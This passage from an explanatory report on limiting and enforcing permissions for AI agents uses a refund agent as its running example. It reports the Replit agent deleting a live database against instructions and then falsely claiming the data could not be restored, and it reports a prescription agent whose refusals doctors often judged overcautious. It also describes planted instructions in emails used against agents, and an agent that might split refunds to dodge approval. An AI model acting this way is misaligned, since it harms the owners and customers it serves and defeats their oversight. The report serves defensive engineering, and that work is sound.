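Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, the bound is approximately 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure.

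Taneja and Weber use the exact formula to set the number of clean runs required for each class of action, and restart the count after every rejection. The last column below shows the average number of approvals this takes if the agent's real failure rate is exactly at the limit. The 1% row applies their method to the shop's case.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs in a row | Average approvals to get there |
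|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,919 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

A much better agent, with a real failure rate of 0.1%, would need only about 350 approvals to complete 299 clean runs in a row. But restarting the count after each rejection also gives a bad agent unlimited attempts. An agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually complete the 59 clean runs meant to show a failure rate below 5%, after about 5,000 approvals on average, or five weeks at the shop if all its requests count. The 95% confidence applies only to a single series of runs whose length the shop fixes in advance.

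A fixed series can reject a good agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The shop can allow for this by planning a longer series that tolerates a few failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control programs such as those for simulated robots, calculates that a 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For the shop's 1% limit at 95% confidence, the same method gives 299, 473 and 628 runs.

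Setting autonomy levels separately for each class of task means evidence takes longer to collect. If the shop gets 50 returned presents a week, collecting 300 cases takes six weeks. For a class with two cases a week, it would take nearly three years. Combining similar classes is faster, but the combined evidence is valid only if the agent handles them equally well.

### Where the calculation fails

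*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for agents, warns against treating the certificates as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on assumptions that audits don't test. One assumption is that the runs are independent, and 300 runs that all handle a return of the same faulty headphones would not be.

The calculation is also little use for rare, severe harms. If the shop could accept the agent exposing a customer's payment details in at most one run in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that the agent meets that limit, or nearly six years of requests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. Even under a modest limit, failures add up when an agent works unattended. At a failure rate of 0.5%, Taneja and Weber expect five failures in 1,000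 actions and a 99.3% chance of at least one. These figures support their decision to exclude the severe classes from promotion. For those classes, the shop needs restrictions that hold however good the agent's record is.

A sound test result can stop applying when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 285 of the 300 clean runs were damage claims and 15 were returned presents. Fifteen clean runs are too few to rule out an 18% failure rate on presents. While presents make up 5% of requests, that rate adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the agent can still be below the 1% limit. If presents rise to 40% of requests, those failures alone bring the overall rate to about 7%.

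After a model update, the 300 clean runs came from a model the shop no longer uses. Under the rules in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, evidence that has expired or no longer applies can't support a promotion. Khan and Kumar would demote an agent if an upgrade increased its share of unchecked work.

But if operators discard all the old evidence after every update, the provider replaces the model every month and a class takes six weeks to collect 300 cases, the agent will never leave review. A compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and require approvals again for a shorter period. The old runs may still be relevant if the new model behaves similarly, but the 3/n formula doesn't show how much they should count.

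### Testing the reviewers

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Taneja and Weber warn that a record of approved runs shows the failure rate under review, while the shop needs to know the rate without review. They add that if a reviewer was catching the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent. That objection seems too strong for their own rule, because each rejection resets the count to zero, so a long series of approvals from a careful reviewer does count in the agent's favour. The main danger is a careless reviewer who approves failures without noticing them.

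Three hundred approvals without a rejection show only that the rate of errors reviewers notice is below 1%. The upper bound on the actual error rate is 1% divided by the share of errors they notice. If reviewers notice half of the errors, the bound is 2%. If they notice 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, the bound is about 7.4%.

The shop can estimate d with seeded checks, the planted rule-breaking refunds suggested earlier to test employees' attention. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 65%. A recorded correction rate of 8% then implies an actual rate of about 16%, or between 12% and 23% if only d is uncertain. That whole range is above the 10% threshold, so the shop shouldn't promote the agent.

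The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Reviewers who spot an $8,000 refund for headphones may still miss a refund on the wrong order, so obvious errors would make them look more careful than they are. The shop also has to leave the planted cases out of the agent's correction rate.

### Letting the agent propose without acting

A trial without action avoids the problem of automatic approval because the employee decides each case without seeing the agent's proposal. The employee works as usual, while the agent receives the same information and records what it would have done. The shop then compares the two decisions. The agent needs access to the order database, but the harness doesn't pass its refund calls to the payment service.

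Someone still has to review disagreements, because the employee may be wrong. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both would make. The trial also stops being realistic once the agent and the employee choose different actions. If the agent would have asked for a photo and the employee didn't, nobody knows what the customer would have sent.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that evidence of good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely carry out the action, and that test results apply to the live environment only under stated conditions. In the trial, the refund agent might choose the right amount every time but never encounter a payment that times out. After the trial, the shop could have staff approve the agent's refunds for a period, then let it pay refunds of up to $20 without approval before raising the limit to $50.

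### Withdrawing autonomy

Demotion can reasonably be faster than promotion. If the shop demotes a good agent by mistake, the result is some unnecessary reviews, whereas a mistaken promotion can cost it money every day until somebody notices. This is a good reason to require a person's authorization for promotion but not for demotion. A single severe violation, such as a payment to the wrong person, should trigger demotion immediately, even in the middle of an evaluation window.

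For ordinary errors, using the same threshold for promotion and demotion would make the agent switch back and forth between levels of autonomy. If its true error rate is 10% and the shop reviews windows of 50 cases, the correction rate will exceed 10% in 38% of windows by chance alone. If the shop promotes at 10% but demotes only above 15%, chance will trigger a demotion in 12% of windows. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends this kind of gap, or a waiting period before the next change.

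Automatic demotion works only if people are available to take over. If the shop has moved its reviewers to other jobs, a demotion on a Friday evening will leave customers waiting until Monday. The shop could keep a few trained reviewers on call, who would stay in practice by checking the random sample of refunds.

### A staged scheme in use

Since January 2026, Utah has been trying a staged scheme in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles patients' requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in phase one.

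Accounts of the next steps differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, and the JAMA Health Forum article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) say phase one ends after 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stricter requirement. Healthesystems describes phase two as a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, followed by random sampling in phase three.

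After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the agent's recommended renewals. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The failure rate is therefore 9% if one doctor's doubt counts as a failure and 3% if it doesn't. 250 cases without a failure would have shown a rate below 1.2%. A required number of patients is a weak test for moving to the next phase unless it comes with a limit on errors.

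These results come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed, and the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Nevertheless, in April Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension.

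The agent also declined 28% of renewal requests, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but it would change the agent partway through the trial, so the cases reviewed before the change would be weaker evidence for moving to phase two.

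## How limits on an agent are written

Some harms are too rare or too severe to test for, so the shop needs limits that don't depend on the agent's track record. Other software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100", only makes a larger refund less likely.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and described the events on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrote that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually.

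When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards, just as it had generated the false statement about recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its recovery tools and started work on a planning-only mode. Users previously could not plan with the agent without risking changes to live code, according to SaaStr. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data.

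Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, describes an enforced limit on the agent, which can read production data through a read-only copy but can't change the production database. Development and production previously shared one database.

Under the new limit, the agent can still delete production data indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on whether the user reads the warning.

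Instructions are still useful alongside enforced rules. If the instructions include the refund limit, the model will request fewer refunds that the payment service would reject. Instructions can also cover behaviour that is hard to enforce, such as a polite tone.

### What a limit can cover

A policy is a machine-readable statement of which actions to allow, refuse or send to a person. It also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. The table gives an example of each kind of limit for the refund agent, with a cautious default.

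| What the limit covers | Example | Default when no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may look up orders and issue refunds | Refuse the call |
| Arguments | A refund must name one existing order | Refuse values that no rule permits |
| Data | The agent may read the current customer's orders | Give no access |
| Destinations | Messages may go only to the customer's address on file | Send nothing |
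| Money | Staff must approve refunds above $50 | Pay nothing |
| Time | Refunds end 30 days after delivery | Permission expires when the run ends |
| Number of steps | A run may include 20 tool calls | Apply a general maximum, then hand the case to staff |
| Reversibility | The agent may edit internal notes, which staff can restore | Treat the action as irreversible and ask staff |
| Other agents | The agent may pass an order number to the warehouse's agent | Pass on no data and no permissions |

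The last row matters because one agent may be able to get around its limits through another. If the refund agent can ask an accounts agent to make payments of up to $1,000, its own $50 limit offers little protection unless the request carries that limit with it.

Refusing by default makes missing rules easier to notice. Suppose the shop adds a tool for printing return labels but forgets to write a rule for it. The agent can't send any labels, and customers will soon complain. If the default is to allow, and the shop forgets a rule for a new store-credit tool, the agent can give away unlimited credit until somebody checks the accounts. But refusing by default also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to list. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), lets each organisation choose its own default.

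### A policy for the refund agent

The shop's first policy might allow refunds of up to $50, require approval up to $100 and refuse anything higher. An agent could follow these rules and still pay out $1,000 in twenty refunds of $50, because the rules apply to each refund separately. It could also split the $80 for the headphones into two payments of $40, and no employee would see either. Even an agent that isn't malicious might do this, because a smaller amount is an obvious thing to try when $80 turns out to need approval.

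The policy therefore needs running totals. It also needs a rule about order, because "verify identity before refunding" depends on what happened earlier in the run. A short version in pseudocode might look like this:

```
If no line applies, refuse.
Under each tool, the first line that applies decides.

lookup_order(order)
    allow      if the order belongs to the customer in this case

verify_identity(order)
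    allow      if the order belongs to the customer in this case

issue_refund(order, amount)
    refuse     unless verify_identity(order) succeeded earlier in this run
    refuse     if amount <= 0
    refuse     if days_since_delivery(order) > 30
    refuse     if refunded(order) + amount > price(order)
    refuse     if refunded(order) + amount > 100
    ask staff  if refunded(order) + amount > 50
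    ask staff  if unapproved_refunds_today() + amount > 3000
    allow      otherwise

send_message(recipient, text)
    allow      if recipient is the customer's address on file

escalate_case(order, reason)
    allow      always
```

If the agent has verified the customer's identity, an $80 refund for the headphones passes the first five refund lines but goes to staff because it exceeds $50. If the agent instead tries two $40 payments, the policy allows the first but sends the second to staff because the order's refunds would total $80.

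Twenty refunds of $50 on twenty different orders can still go through without approval, and they may all be correct. But staff have to approve any refund that would take the day's unapproved total above $3,000. If the software keeps that total correctly, the agent can't pay out more than $3,000 in a day without approval, whatever the model does. The shop could also limit the total for each customer, to catch somebody who claims on many orders.

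These rules are reliable only if the facts they use are accurate. The refund total should come from the payment records, and the identity check from the tool that performed it. If the refund call instead had a field called `identity_verified`, the model could fill in "true" without checking anyone's identity. Palumbo and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees hold only if the facts supplied to the policy are accurate.

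### Progent: permissions for each call

Researchers have designed special languages for such policies, and the languages differ in what a rule can refer to. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that allow or forbid calls to a particular tool, depending on the call's arguments. In their running example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. One rule, slightly simplified, is

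```
allow send_slack_msg when to = alice
```

One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call to send email because no rule allows it. Progent applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

The main test of Progent used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still did its ordinary tasks about as well. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the figures could differ for current ones.

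Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions required for the task. The refund agent must be able to issue refunds, for instance, so a customer who lies about broken headphones can get a refund without breaking any rule.

Progent's conditions also refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can't add up earlier refunds. Progent can replace its rules during a run with changes proposed by a language model. That model could lower the refund limit after each payment, but the running total would depend on the model getting every update right.

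### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the software asks the user before any transfer to somebody outside the family. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action instead, or have the model reconsider. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

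A programmer writes each condition as a function in ordinary code, which can take the run's history as input. The shop could therefore write a function called `refund_total_over_50` and use it in a rule that requires staff approval.

The researchers tested their rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 categories of risk. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. This figure excludes two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the intended flaw. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they appeared harmless.

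Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the result shows that the language can express known dangers, but not how well a shop's rules would handle a danger nobody had anticipated.

### VIGIL: rules over the history of a run

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a language for rules that depend on several steps. One of its forms, `prec(A, B)`, means that action A may happen only after action B. The shop's identity rule would look roughly like this:

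```
prec(issue_refund with order = x,
     verify_identity with order = x and status = success)
```

The variable x requires both calls to concern the same order. Without it, the agent could verify the customer's identity for one order and refund a different one. Other rules forbid an action altogether or require another action to follow it, such as a confirmation message after every refund.

The main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. The researchers compared VIGIL with the other two systems and with a language model that read the whole run.

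| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Good runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's own developers chose these runs to test violations that spread over several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the three rule systems' results were much closer. VIGIL caught 99% of violations, AgentSpec 97% and Progent 95%. The developers also describe AgentSpec as judging one pending action at a time, but its conditions can take the run's history as input, so AgentSpec might have done better with different rules.

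Refusing by default can block safe actions. Progent raised 47 false alarms because its rules had to list every safe command, file path and argument, and they left many out. A shop with five tools needs a much shorter list.

VIGIL can apply its rules only to actions it observes. It missed a violation in one run where the agent called a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, skipping a required check in between. VIGIL recorded only the call to the script. Similarly, if the shop had a `close_case` tool that also paid any refund due, a rule about `issue_refund` wouldn't apply to those payments.

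VIGIL's published grammar can compare values and the order of events but can't add amounts, so it could express the shop's identity rule but not its running totals. AgentSpec could express both, but only by putting the difficult parts in ordinary code, which is harder to analyse automatically. The shop may be better off combining a simple policy language with a payment service that keeps the totals.

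### Turning written rules into code

Most companies already have written rules, and somebody has to translate them into policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

Language models can write a first draft of the rules, but they make mistakes too. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of all risky actions. A team that reviewed only the flagged actions would overestimate the rules, because it would not see the risky actions they missed.

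VIGIL also uses a language model to translate written rules. In one case, the original rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single meeting. To reduce translation errors, VIGIL limits the model to actions and values that occur in the run, and it reports any clause it can't translate. These measures don't catch a missing qualifier, because the resulting rule is still valid.

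Test cases on either side of each condition are a better safeguard. For the calendar rule, one test would move a single meeting and another would move 50. The shop would test refunds of $50.00 and $50.01, and deliveries made 30 and 31 days ago. To write the tests, the shop would also have to settle questions that its policy leaves open, such as whether the $50 includes shipping.

Written rules are sometimes incomplete or contradictory. Li and colleagues examined 216 runs in which agents used published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In a bundle from the data company Databricks, one document required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or outdated. Other documents included instructions to run the tool's commands without repeating this condition, and the agent ran them although the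 version check hadn't succeeded. Skills from the chipmaker NVIDIA set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

Even a perfect translation would reproduce such gaps. If the shop's returns page allows 30 days but its warranty page covers faulty goods for two years, the pseudocode above would reject valid warranty claims. A manager has to decide which page applies before anyone writes the rule.

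### Words that resist definition

Some rules contain words that no one can define completely. For example, the shop's handbook might include the rule "grant any reasonable request". A programmer could replace "reasonable" with conditions the software can check, such as a first claim within 90 days and a photo of the damage. But the software would then grant a dishonest customer's request if it met both conditions, and refuse an honest customer whose second pair of headphones also broke.

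*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) uses refunds to illustrate a related gap. An agent may have permission to pay refunds up to a certain amount, but that permission doesn't determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's attention or the customer's consent. The paper proposes separate rules for such questions. For example, the owner could require approval when the agent's confidence is low. That rule would be of limited use for the refund agent, because most models' stated confidence on customer-service tasks is a poor guide to which cases they got wrong.

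The shop could instead have a language model judge whether each request is reasonable and use the answer as a condition in the policy. The software would apply the condition exactly, but the model's answer could still be wrong, or differ between two customers with the same complaint.

The model's mistakes do less damage if its judgement can only make the outcome stricter. If the model classifies a request as unreasonable, the case goes to staff. Otherwise, the refund still has to meet every other rule, so the shop can lose at most $50 per order without approval. When the model wrongly flags a request, staff do an unnecessary review and an honest customer waits longer, so the shop should check how often staff overrule it.

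### Who may change the policy

An agent that can edit its own policy has no fixed limits, so the organization running it has to keep the policy where none of the agent's tools can change it. Coding agents need particular care because the policy may be a file in the project they are editing.

Some systems nevertheless let a language model propose changes during a run. Progent does this because a task may turn out to need other tools, but a planted instruction could mislead the model into requesting a dangerous permission. Progent therefore separates changes that only remove permissions from those that add any. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, changing to a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

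A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update narrows a policy if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent checks this with a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. Suppose the shop replaces a $50 refund limit with "$40, or $60 if the reason is damage". This lowers the limit for most refunds, but the solver would find that a $55 refund for damage is newly allowed. Progent applies narrowing updates automatically and requires approval for all others. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

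In the main test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for more permissions, so the 1.0% attack rate doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The guarantee against unwanted permissions still depends on the user's attention, because approving a malicious request gives the agent the permission. Testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely heavily on user approval.

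Narrowing an agent's permissions gives an attacker no new ones, and in that sense it is safe, as Shi and colleagues say, but it can still harm customers. If the shop lowers the refund limit after a customer has sent the headphones back but before the agent has paid the refund, the customer has neither the headphones nor the money until somebody steps in.

Several parties may also have authority over the same agent. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add a policy, in a fixed order of priority. A lower-ranking policy can add restrictions but can't permit what a higher-ranking one forbids. Kaul and colleagues similarly apply the strictest of several verdicts, and a person's approval can satisfy a requirement for review but can't extend what the agent is permitted to do. If the refund agent can issue refunds only up to $100, an employee can't make it issue a $400 refund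 by clicking "approve". The employee would have to issue the refund through their own account.

Their scheme also has the owner digitally sign each version of the rules, and each action's record identifies the version that applied. An auditor who questions a refund from March can then look up the rules in force at the time, even if the shop has changed them since.

The shop could sensibly let any manager on duty lower a limit immediately, for example during a suspected fraud, but require a senior manager's authorization and a fresh run of the tests to raise one. After lowering a limit, the manager should check for unfinished cases that can no longer proceed because of the change.

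### What Singapore asks organisations to specify

Governments have begun to ask for such limits too. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers organisations that use agents built by other companies.

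A summary published by Mondaq lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. Under the first, an organisation should decide which uses suit an agent, based on the agent's access to sensitive data and its level of autonomy. It should then define limits and permission policies for each agent's autonomy and for the tools and systems the agent can use.

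For the refund agent, the autonomy limit would be $50, above which staff must approve a refund. The tool limit would be the five tools listed in the pseudocode. The system limit would restrict the agent to the order database and the payment service, so it could not access payroll, for example.

IMDA updated the framework on May 20, 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the new version adds case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily. This bias is a particular concern for the "ask staff" lines in the shop's policy.

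## How limits are enforced while an agent runs

Under the shop's policy, refunds above $50 go to staff, but the policy works only if software checks every proposed refund against it. This check happens at the enforcement point, which is between the agent and the payment service, so a tool call is only a proposal until the enforcement point lets it through. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) similarly separates what the model proposes from what the host application authorises.

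### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose the agent has verified the customer's identity, and the model outputs a call to refund $80 for the headphones in order A173. The enforcement point handles the call in six steps:

1. It identifies the agent and the customer from the platform's own session records.
2. It checks the arguments. The order must exist and belong to this customer, and the amount must be a positive number.
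3. It looks up the facts that the policy needs, such as the price, the delivery date and the total already refunded on the order, which is $0.
4. It applies the policy. Because $80 is more than $50, it holds the call and asks an employee.
5. If the employee approves, it sends the refund to the payment service, using a credential that the model never receives.
6. It records the call, the facts, the policy version, the employee's decision and the payment service's reply.

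Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a similar sequence in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, with separate risk and budget checks before the action and a check of the result afterwards.

In step 4, the enforcement point could also allow the call, refuse it or change it. Changes are most useful for data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can remove a field from a database's reply. With such a system, the shop could delete the card number from an order before the model reads it. Changing a payment is riskier. If the enforcement point cut the refund from $80 to $50, the model might still promise the customer $80.

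An approval should cover only the exact call that the employee saw. A later call for $90 needs a new approval. Millstone and colleagues also require a deadline, after which the system refuses the call, and protection against carrying out an approved call twice. The facts may change while the call waits, for example if an employee refunds part of the order by hand, so the shop should check the total again before paying.

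Developers disagree about what to tell an agent when its action is refused. FORGE, from Palumbo and colleagues, returns the reason and a suggestion, which helps the agent correct its mistake. Millstone and colleagues return only a general failure message, because a reason also reveals the policy to anyone testing its limits. For a refund agent, a short reason such as "identity not verified" probably helps more than it harms, since the shop already publishes most of its refund rules.

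### Conditions for a guarantee

Under certain conditions, the shop can guarantee that its agent never refunds more than $50 on an order without approval, whatever the model outputs.

Every refund has to pass through the enforcement point. Palumbo and colleagues call this "complete mediation" and guarantee nothing about routes without a check. The simplest way for the shop to meet this condition is to have the payment service accept the agent's refunds only from the enforcement point. A new tool then can't pay anyone until a developer connects it to that point.

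The agent must not be able to change the policy or its own identity. If the identity came from the model's call, the model could enter the name of another agent with a higher limit. FORGE therefore checks a certificate, token or key before it applies the policy.

The enforcement point also has to block an action when it can't complete a check, which engineers call failing closed. If the payment records are unavailable, the total already refunded is unknown, and treating it as zero would let a second refund through. The drawback is that during an outage every customer has to wait or deal with an employee.

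The policy, the facts and the enforcement software all have to be correct. Separating proposals from execution doesn't ensure this, and Jin and colleagues say that Agentao offers no formal guarantee of safety.

### Two refunds at the same time

A correct check can still fail if two calls arrive together. Suppose the model requests two $40 refunds on order A173 in one output, and the harness runs both at once. Each check reads a refunded total of $0 and allows the payment because $40 is within the $50 limit. The customer gets $80, and no employee sees either refund. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

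Agents often request several actions at once. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, about a third of the airline agents' tool-calling turns contained more than one call, as did about a fifth of the retail agents'. The written policies in both tests required agents to make one call at a time.

The usual fix is to check and update the total in a single step that no other call can interrupt. The first call raises the total from $0 to $40 before any money moves. The second call then reads the total as $40, calculates a new total of $80 and goes to staff. Only refunds on the same order have to go through this step one at a time for this limit, but the $3,000 daily limit requires it of every unapproved refund.

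This early update is a reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes it from a preliminary check, which rejects a call that is too large but sets nothing aside. The system releases the reservation if it can confirm that the action never started, and counts the full amount if the outcome is unclear. For the shop, a payment that times out would keep its $40 reserved until the payment records show whether the customer received it. A later error in the accounts doesn't undo a payment, so the system keeps unresolved reservations for someone to settle.

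Another solution is to divide the budget in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026) tests this with three agents running at the same time, each expecting to need 31 units of a shared budget. If they share 60 units without reservations, all three can start because each sees enough money for itself. Dividing the 60 equally gives each agent 20, so none can start. With a budget of 100, each got 33, and all three finished at a total cost of 69. Division prevents overspending without making the agents wait for each other, but one agent can run out while another has money left.

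FORGE delays each decision until its records include everything that led to the call. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the records can still be incomplete if one piece of code starts several tasks at once.

### Limits around the enforcement point

The policy may be missing a rule, or the enforcement software may have a bug. Other limits reduce the damage in these cases, but none of them covers everything.

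| Protection | Example in the shop | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A credential works for one customer's orders and expires when the run ends | Wrong actions on those orders before it expires |
| Isolated execution environment | Code that the agent runs can reach one folder and no outside addresses | Harm through the tools that the agent is allowed to use |
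| Spending and step caps | A run stops after 20 tool calls or $2 of model use | A single harmful call |
| Staged changes | Edits to order notes stay in a copy until they pass a check | Payments and emails, which take effect outside the copy |
| Stop control | An employee can halt every run at once | Whatever happened before the employee noticed |

Narrow credentials matter because, as Millstone and colleagues point out, a person normally opens just the records needed for a job, while an agent with the same credential can go through every record it can reach. Sharma and Shah recommend permissions that specify the tool, the data, the range of each argument and how long the permission lasts. They also recommend that the operator be able to withdraw permissions at any time.

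*Concordat* (2026), a system for building agents, caps the tokens, tool calls and dollars a run can use, and stops the run when any of these budgets runs out. Before each model call, it also limits the reply to the tokens that remain. It has no built-in model prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent. An earlier version let runs continue after the dollar budget ran out. The developers have since fixed this, but the bug is a reason for a shop to test its caps before relying on them.

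A stop control has to stop calls to the model and also deal with actions the agent has already started. If the agent has sent a refund request, the payment service will still process it. Sharma and Shah propose cancelling unfinished calls, withdrawing the agent's credentials, closing its sessions and writing a final record. Where a call can't be cancelled, the system should record how to make up for its effects.

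### FORGE: rules about where information came from

Whether an action is safe can depend on where its contents came from. Emailing a summary of a public document to an outsider may be fine, while emailing one that also draws on a confidential file is not. FORGE therefore keeps a graph of events, in which each message, tool call and result links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule against leaks then looks like this, slightly simplified:

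```
deny(a) if external_send(a) and tainted(a) and has_secret(a)

tainted(e) if untrusted_input(e)
tainted(e) if depends_on(e, f) and tainted(f)
```

The last line labels as "tainted" anything that depends on a tainted event, however many steps lie between them. Similar lines define `has_secret`. The links also run between agents, so if the refund agent reads bank details in a customer's letter and passes them to an accounts agent, a rule can still trace the details back to the letter.

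Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look up official drug information and need a supervisor's approval in each session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents that were refused had to request approval and try again.

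The costs were higher against the planted instructions in AgentDojo. In every test below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each set of tool results.

| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| A model picks the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE checks the origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |
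| FORGE blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |

Checking the origin of each argument stopped about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark counts some attempts that FORGE blocked as successful attacks, and excluding them lowers the attack rate from 0.9% to 0.2%. But the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with these checks in place. A much simpler list of permitted tools stopped 78% of the attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by half as much, so it could be the better choice where a successful attack would do little harm. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might find more ways to finish a task after a refusal.

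On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, FORGE raised agents' average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The calls it blocked included 24 attempts to send a retail refund to a destination the policy didn't allow. It blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those 68.

These rules mostly blocked real mistakes, and the explanations helped the agents correct them. In the airline tests, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for combinations of model and task where FORGE had blocked something, and stayed at 84.8% for the others. Not every model benefited, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

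The checks themselves were very fast, with a median time of 0.72 milliseconds when 32 agents ran at once. The average airline task went from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and retail tasks took about as long as before. These results are the most relevant ones for the refund agent, but they depended on several dozen rules for each kind of business. Somebody has to write and maintain those rules.

### Tether: running a command before accepting its effects

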